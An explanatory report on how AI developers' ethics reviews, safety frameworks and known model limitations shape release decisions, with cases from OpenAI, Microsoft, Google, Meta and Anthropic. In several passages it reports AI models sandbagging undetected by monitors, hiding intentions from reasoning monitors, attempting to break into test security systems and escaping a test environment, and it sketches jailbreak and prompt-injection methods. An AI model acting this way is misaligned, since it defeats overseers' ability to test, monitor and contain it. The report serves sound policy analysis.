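# How AI developers' ethics review and disclosure of known model limitations affect release decisions

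## What are an ethics review, a known limitation and a release decision?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. They learn to do this from training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that build the models, known as developers, test each new one before outsiders use it and nearly always find faults. They repair some of the faults and describe others in public documents. Some faults remain in the model when it is released.

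A release decision is the choice to make a model or product available, including to whom, when and with which restrictions. A known limitation is a fault or weakness that the developer has observed or measured before making that decision. An ethics review is a company's internal examination of a planned AI system for harm to people, rights or society, and is one of the places where the company discusses known limitations.

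Most large developers also have a safety framework, a published set of rules on how to test models for severe risks and what must be in place before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. In an ethics review, such as Microsoft's, developers consider who could be harmed or lose rights when a system is used for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants, while under a safety framework they assess whether the model's capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, whatever product the model ends up in.

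### The steps of release

A model usually passes through several of the following steps on its way from the laboratory to the public, and the developer can stop at any of them.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees and the company's own systems | All access, at once |
| Selected partners | Chosen testers and customers | All access, with little disruption |
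| Paid access for developers | Outside programmers and firms | Access, though products built on the model may break |
| Consumer product | The general public | Access, but not the answers people have already acted on |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Nothing |

Staff use counts as a step because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI paused staff use of a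 model built for long, open-ended tasks after monitoring revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access. The company could reverse this step easily because nobody outside it depended on the model.

In the next three steps, the model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. Outside programmers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends opening such access to a few selected customers first. The developer can then update or shut down every running copy with minimal disruption, and a fault that the tests missed harms fewer people, though that advantage shrinks as more customers gain access.

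Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone who has them run the model on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models have "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that safeguards are relatively easy to remove from a downloaded copy, and lists careful filtering of the training data as the protection that is currently hardest to remove. Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer that discovers dangerous knowledge in a finished model a week before it plans to publish the weights has already missed the best time to act.

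The irreversible step sometimes involves strong models too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. On that test, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model of the time.

The reversible steps stay reversible only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

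### Four faults that recur

A model hallucinates when it confidently states something false. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, describes one way to measure this in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its model tests. The company asks a model factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up, and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones. It evidently declined fewer questions, which helps users who can check the answers but may hurt those who cannot.

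Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Bengio and colleagues link it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. People tend to rate agreement highly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who shares a haiku. The model calls it lovely, striking and memorable but doesn't mention that the last line has six syllables instead of the five a haiku requires.

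Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a message. It matters most for agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email or operating a computer. For instance, a line of invisible text can tell the model to forward the user's private correspondence, and the model may follow it, harming a user who typed nothing wrong.

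A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past a model's safeguards and make it do something it would normally refuse. Users have put forbidden requests into Morse code, translated them into languages that are scarce in the training data, and split them into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. One initiative that Bengio and colleagues describe collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist most of the older methods, but attackers keep finding new ones.

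No developer has eliminated any of these four faults, so a company that waited for a model without known limitations would never release one. The release decision depends on how bad a fault is, who will encounter it and what the developer has done about it.

### Known, foreseeable and unforeseen

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from Anthropic, had a known limitation: it was vulnerable to prompt injection. On one benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time overall, but 24.4% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic measured this weakness, published the results and released the model in October 2026. But the overall rate was far below the 83.2% of the previous version, Haiku 4.5, and the test left out the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products.

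A foreseeable limitation is one that a careful developer would expect from earlier models or from the intended use, even though nobody has yet observed it in the new model. For example, researchers have found that harmful behaviour by chatbots is more common in languages that made up little of the training data. Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot only in English and then markets it in Tanzania. The developer has strong reason to think the safeguards are weaker in Swahili, even though it hasn't measured them. Without this category, a developer could shorten its list of known limitations by testing less.

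Some faults are too unexpected for anyone to think of looking for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, and a check of its verbal habits found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The training signal meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words, and the habit then spread to answers given without the personality.

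This habit was harmless, but a harmful fault would follow the same sequence. An unforeseen limitation becomes a known one once developers discover it. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. By then the habit was a known limitation, and OpenAI added an instruction to avoid the subject.

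### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Model release became a subject of public debate in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated production of abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. The post also mentions ordinary faults, including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI was worried about what the model did well, and these faults do not seem to have affected its decision.

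OpenAI held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), along with the training data and training code. It published a version less than a tenth of that size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that OpenAI staged the release to allow time to analyse risks and benefits between one size and the next. Meanwhile, four universities and research centres studied whether people believed the larger versions' text, whether extremists could use it, what biases it had and whether software could detect it.

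Reactions to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 were mixed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, found academic specialists largely negative, with some saying the model was nothing special. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but thought the release strategy could have been much better and objected to unsupported hints of danger. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also used a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

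When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a Cornell survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the company took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Other findings weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but three months earlier the company had written that a working detector would probably need 99.9% or better. OpenAI released the model with that problem unsolved. It also published a model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how it was tested and where it fails.

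It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay prevented anything. The lack of observed misuse could equally mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never large. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats and that determined groups could build such a model themselves. Staging let OpenAI learn from each release before making the next, but because each model size was available for download, it could not withdraw any of them, a limit that later hosted releases do not share.

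### Four responses to a known flaw

A developer that knows of a flaw before launch can fix it first, restrict access, release with a warning, or not release at all.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the first response, a fix, compulsory for some severe risks. The company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A fix need not change the model itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards around the model.

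Restricting access can mean admitting fewer people or allowing fewer uses. Anthropic put broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 than on its smaller models, and these also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm, including work by legitimate biologists.

When a developer releases a model with a warning, the flaw remains and users have to do part of the work of handling it. OpenAI released GPT-2 with a description of its biases in the model card, and Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 with a warning about its vulnerability to hidden instructions.

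The last response is to withhold the model. In May 2019, Hugging Face, a company that builds and shares language software, released a demonstration chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided not to release the large version. One developer's refusal is effective only as long as others refuse too, and by August of that year OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

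## What happens in an ethics review inside a technology company?

Before a company can fix a flaw, restrict access, add a warning or hold a product back, someone inside it has to notice the flaw and argue for acting on it. In large technology companies, some of this happens in an ethics review. Microsoft has documented its review process in more detail than Google or Meta have.

Microsoft's own employees review its products. The Office of Responsible AI manages the rules and oversees the hardest cases. Responsible AI Champions work inside the product groups and help colleagues follow the rules. A council led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott meets every quarter to oversee the programme, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

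### From the first form to the launch

Under the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that Microsoft (2022) made public, a review begins while the product team is still deciding what to build. The team fills in an impact assessment, which reviewers must approve before development starts. The team then updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so some details of the 2022 text may no longer apply.

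The team also records known limitations in the impact assessment. In its guide to the form, Microsoft gives the example of a speech-to-text system that performs poorly when several people are talking near the user. The team also has to work out who is harmed when the system fails predictably. For example, a web filter that wrongly blocks a safe site loses the site's owner visitors, and one that lets a malicious site through may harm children more than adults. Microsoft suggests that teams imagine a very negative news story about their product.

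For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, Microsoft employees answer a small set of factual questions. Software then sorts the product by risk and assigns the matching requirements. One question might be whether the product can send email on a user's behalf. An engineer can answer that without training in ethics, but would need such training to answer a question like "could this product harm society?" A careless answer could still lead the software to assign too few requirements to a risky product, and Microsoft says it has added quality control to make sure the assessments fit the products.

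Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes core requirements that always apply and additional ones for particular scenarios. For example, a policy on sensitive interactions covers chatbots that remember their users and hold open-ended conversations with them over many sessions. Developers must limit how far such a chatbot behaves like a person and help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger protections for young people.

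The level of risk also determines who does the red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that product teams generally do this themselves, and that the company checks their work as part of its launch review. For high-risk products, a central AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, does the red teaming instead. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft now handles nearly 2,500 generative AI cases a year, so the people who built a product evidently do much of the testing.

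Teams also set release criteria, such as a maximum error rate, and measure the product against them. Under the 2022 Standard, if a product misses the criteria for human oversight, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If it misses the criteria for reliability, the team has to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. Neither rule requires the team to fix the problem before release, so the product can still go on sale with a plan attached or a shorter list of recommended uses.

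The Standard is firmer about some high-stakes uses that need extra quality checks. If a product fails those checks, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed. Individual teams can also set stricter rules. For example, the team behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on the company's websites, halts a deployment if automated tests show that the assistant's answers aren't good enough.

After launch, the team has to monitor the product and be ready to withdraw it. Under the 2022 Standard, the team records how long it would take to roll back the whole system or switch off a single feature, and how it would tell customers. If evidence shows that the product isn't fit for one of its intended uses, the team must stop promoting that use and alert customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

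Some faults become known only at this stage. Microsoft received more than 11,000 reports of possible problems through its security response centre in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to open files without the standard audit log recording it. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the gap, and repaired the log.

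### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

Microsoft gives special treatment to three categories of use.

| Category | What it covers | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Uses on a list that the Office of Responsible AI maintains | Limits or forbids them | Social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits |
| Sensitive use | Uses with serious effects on people or society | Reviews each case and sets extra requirements | Software that prioritises access to healthcare |
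| Unsupported use | Foreseeable uses outside the product's design and testing, or that Microsoft advises against | Warns customers | Checking signatures with a tool built to read handwriting |

Microsoft doesn't always forbid the uses it classes as restricted. Its 2025 filing describes specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. But when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, deployments in a restricted category "cannot proceed". The list of restricted uses also changes with the law. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes new restricted uses that match the practices banned by the European Union's AI Act.

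Labelling a use as unsupported is the mildest measure, because the product still goes on sale and the label works only if customers read and follow it.

A product goes to a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

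Because the triggers include misuse, a team can't avoid review by saying it never intended the harmful use. The reviewers have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law and social science, among other fields, and can call on a wider panel that includes human rights specialists. The reviewers often impose requirements beyond the Standard.

*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated Microsoft training module, describes a police case that shows how reviewers can split a project into parts. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to identify drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported the request, and a Responsible AI Champion gathered the facts and looked for earlier cases that might settle it. The case then went to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory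 committee on AI ethics. Novel, high-impact cases could go further, to the company's senior leaders.

The working group refused to support the use in traffic stops because it considered the technology too immature for a setting where a wrong match could lead to a wrongful arrest. The customer dropped the idea. The group allowed a trial version for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system and the agency trained its staff. Lighting and camera angles are easier to control in a prison than at the roadside, and prison staff already know who the inmates are.

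Approval with conditions can also change how a product works. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings, and the main danger is that it will add something the findings don't support. After a Sensitive Uses review, the developers left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft without a radiologist's approval. Microsoft first tried it on 40,000 reports with just over 100 radiologists. Microsoft reports that by the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many of those drafts contained an error that a busy radiologist overlooked.

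### How many products do reviewers stop?

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. The generative AI caseload, now almost 50 a week, has nearly doubled in about a year and a half, from just over 1,300 cases in 2024. The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 cases since 2019, roughly a quarter of them in the latest year. Over 30% of the recent Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or other products that act with some autonomy.

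The chapters on release decisions in the 2025 and 2026 reports don't give the number of products that reviewers refused, delayed or changed. The totals therefore measure the reviewers' workload, and they would be the same whether reviewers had redesigned half of the products or approved every one. The detailed case studies don't show how much difference the reviewers made either, since Microsoft chose them and they describe products that it went on to release.

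Microsoft states in the training module that reviewers advised some teams not to proceed. In April 2019, Smith said publicly that the company had rejected a California police agency's request to put facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* reports that Microsoft had concluded the system would lead officers to hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately often, because its training pictures showed mostly white men. Such accounts are hard to check, since a spokesman declined to name the customers the company had turned down (Claims Journal, 2019).

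Microsoft has also withdrawn technology it was already selling. Mui (2022) reported in *A.I. that guesses your emotions could be misused and shouldn't be available*, an article for Fortune, that the company would halt sales of facial recognition that predicts a person's emotions. Sarah Bird, a Microsoft product manager quoted in the article, said that experts disagree about how to define emotions and that the link between expression and feeling doesn't hold across regions and populations. The second problem is an unusual known limitation because a better model might not fix it.

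A refusal rate would be useful but would need careful interpretation, because a low rate could mean that the reviewers are weak or that product teams have learned what reviewers will reject and no longer propose it. Microsoft could make its figures much more informative by reporting how many cases ended in approval without changes, approval with conditions, delay, withdrawal or refusal.

### The five tests of MAI-Image-1

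MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025, shows what the testing part of a review involves. Its developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, and filtered harmful images out of the training data. Microsoft then describes five steps:

1. The team tested the model with no external safeguards, using hostile prompts that included jailbreaks. It produced some harmful images, as nearly all image generators do in that state.
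2. The team switched on filters that screen both the user's request and the finished picture. These worked well overall but left some borderline cases.
3. The team tried the filtered system on Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts. A small number of images needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
4. The team ran the improved system on a public benchmarking platform. The filters blocked additional images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.
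5. The team examined child safety separately. It found that the model could draw children when the user hadn't explicitly asked for any, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline".

Responding to the last finding required a trade-off. Such a filter typically scores each request or image and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more dangerous pictures, but also more harmless ones. Microsoft considered mistakes involving children more serious, so it made the filter stricter and accepted that it would wrongly block some images. For example, the filter may now block a request for a picture of a family picnic.

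After the tests, the model could still produce harmful images without its filters, so the product's safety depends on keeping them in place. Microsoft describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all planned safeguards are in place, only in words such as "minor" and "ambiguous". It doesn't publish the rate of wrongly blocked images, which could be one in ten or one in a thousand. Outsiders can follow the reasoning behind the stricter threshold but can't judge whether Microsoft chose the right one.

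The successor, MAI-Image-2, kept the same basic safeguards. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 of its pictures by hand and found very few that might be harmful. One of these showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low and released the model in spring 2026.

### Google and Meta

Google began reviewing projects after it published its AI principles in June 2018. In an update that December, it described a responsible innovation team that made the first assessment, a group of senior experts who advised, and a council of executives who decided the hardest cases. Reviewers considered how large, severe and likely a project's benefits and harms were. They had completed more than 100 reviews by the time of the update. Google wrote that most of the projects fitted the principles, and that it had modified some and held back a small number, including a general-purpose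 facial recognition service. This account is vague, but it includes more information about outcomes than Microsoft's totals do.

The principles originally included a list of applications that Google would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. The new version commits the company to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite the list and has to argue that the project fails this test. Google had also reorganised its reviewers by then, as Wired reported in January 2024 that the company had split up the responsible innovation team.

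Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews new features for risks to privacy, to young people and to the spread of harmful content. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the privacy reviews. For years, human reviewers did almost all of the work, and a feature could not launch without their approval.

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those that raised new risks, but no longer by default.

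Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still assess novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. This approach is defensible because software applies the same rule every time, and reviewers who spend less time on trivial updates have more for difficult products. But NPR reported that, according to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, where a feature that looks routine can do serious harm. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as technology took over some of the work.

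Microsoft also uses software to sort its products and assign requirements. The main difference is that Microsoft's teams then submit their cases to experts for guidance, whereas under the plan that NPR described, most Meta projects would go from the questionnaire to launch without a specialist looking at them. Meta's product teams would check their own work, often with a launch date approaching.

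### What have outside ethics boards added?

Internal reviewers depend on the company for their jobs, a problem that an outside board could in principle correct. In March 2019, Google announced such a board, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power to block a product.

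Google's ethics council lasted nine days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The dispute was about who should be a member, so it provides little evidence about whether such a council could have improved Google's decisions.

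Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, kept an outside board for longer and got more from it. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned in protest, and the company paused the project. The public resignations had an effect within days, after the board's formal advice had failed to stop the plan, but members can resign only once.

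OpenAI also has an outside group, a council of eight experts formed in October 2025 to advise on how its products affect users' well-being. OpenAI stated that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

Companies also hire outsiders to test particular products. These testers have a narrower job but see the faults more directly. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. For Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, it recruited members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries to judge the answers. One concern in that review was that a user might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after such a flight can be a sign of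 a blood clot. The developers designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

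## How do leading AI developers decide whether a new model may be released?

Besides any ethics review, developers make a separate release decision for their most capable models, using rules they set in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and lists features that many share, such as set times for testing, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight. The frameworks differ in who makes the decision and how firmly the rules bind that person.

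### OpenAI's tests and thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs extra safeguards, in most cases before release. If it reaches the Critical threshold, it needs safeguards even during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
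| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than human scientists, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

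OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available tools, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. It runs automated tests first. Reaching a score set in advance for each test suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. Specialists can then run slower and more expensive studies, including biology laboratory experiments.

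OpenAI staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges the evidence as a whole, not the scores alone, and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more research. It treats each score as a minimum, since better tools may later enable the same model to do more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

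In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed that the model had such capabilities. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page.

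All these tests depend on the model trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but a model that did would lower its own scores in the Capabilities Report. The Preparedness Framework's remedy is either to find a test that overcomes the underperformance or to assume a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

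### Who can say no at OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on release and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. The leaders can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

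The chief executive answers to the board of directors, which can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The people who know the evidence best therefore can't stop a release unless they persuade someone above them.

The case for this arrangement is that a committee on catastrophic risk has no particular skill in judging the benefits of a release, and that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. But the same person also answers for OpenAI's revenue and competitive position, and the board can correct for that only if its committee learns of a disagreement in time. The Decoder noted that the April 2025 revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

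OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information. OpenAI gives the public the test results and its reasons for the release. In the framework, it does not commit to telling the public when its leaders have overruled the group, and neither of its two September posts on Astra mentions what the group recommended.

### How much protection is enough?

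A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. Staff first write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each one, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The framework doesn't attach a number to this phrase.

OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims about misuse by malicious people: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Astra's safeguards drew on all three. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to extract help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, and OpenAI initially gave the most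 advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

If the classifiers caught nine out of ten of the hostile requests that Astra doesn't refuse, the share that gets through would fall from 8.5% to 0.85%, or about one in 118. That might be low enough against a casual attacker, but a patient one can try hundreds of times, so the company also has to detect and ban the account quickly. This estimate assumes that the model and the classifiers fail independently, but a cleverly disguised request may fool both.

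OpenAI also had to consider harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cyber tasks so hard that cheating was tempting, and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and released Astra on 3 September 2026.

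The developer therefore released the model because it judged that better behaviour outweighed the model being harder to monitor. That judgement may well have been right, but much of the evidence of better behaviour came from tests, and a developer is less likely to notice that tests were misleading when the model is harder to monitor.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its three capability tiers largely follow the Preparedness Framework's older thresholds, with the second tier close to High and the third close to Critical in cybersecurity and biology.

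If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't release the model until further measures reduce the risk. If OpenAI decides that the risk is acceptable, it writes down why, and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, such as connecting the model to new tools. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on a release, so the chief executive keeps the final say.

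Both frameworks concentrate on release. OpenAI also tightened its rules for earlier stages after one of its research models broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the reviews OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI examines both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, and it can stop training or call off the release if the evidence falls short.

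During research, a model works in an isolated environment. Once staff start using it for their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how it would have behaved. For Astra, the company described this alignment evaluation as "blocking", meaning a model can't go into staff use until it passes. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts that the model set off while staff were using it. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

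OpenAI wants to support these decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. The writer starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not escape from its training environment", divides it into smaller claims about the network, the monitoring and the model's behaviour, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim, which is harder to do with a long list of test scores.

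In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework for them. It also said developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This would make the decision months earlier, when the company has spent less on the model and has less reason to look for a favourable answer.

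### What if a rival releases a dangerous model?

The Preparedness Framework contains a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it has to meet three further conditions:

- its assessment is that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
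- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, which is the risk that one more release adds to what already exists. By this reasoning, if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict refusals from ChatGPT will stop few attacks but still hinder people who repair security flaws.

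The conditions are weaker than they look because OpenAI assesses the overall risk itself, and the third condition ties its standards to those of the least careful competitor. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI scores 90. If a rival releases a comparable model that scores 40, OpenAI could drop to 50. A third company with a similar clause could then cite the same rival and drop from 80 to 45. Both companies would still score above the rival, and each may have added little risk by itself, but users would have three poorly protected models to choose from instead of one. The duty to announce the change is probably the best protection, because critics could object before other developers followed.

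A rival's behaviour can also affect the decision without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when this consideration decides the outcome. OpenAI said that the safeguards for Astra were sufficient under the framework, and it did not invoke a rival's release.

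### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model, whatever competitors did, if the model's abilities advanced faster than the safeguards the policy required. The third version, from February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

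Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

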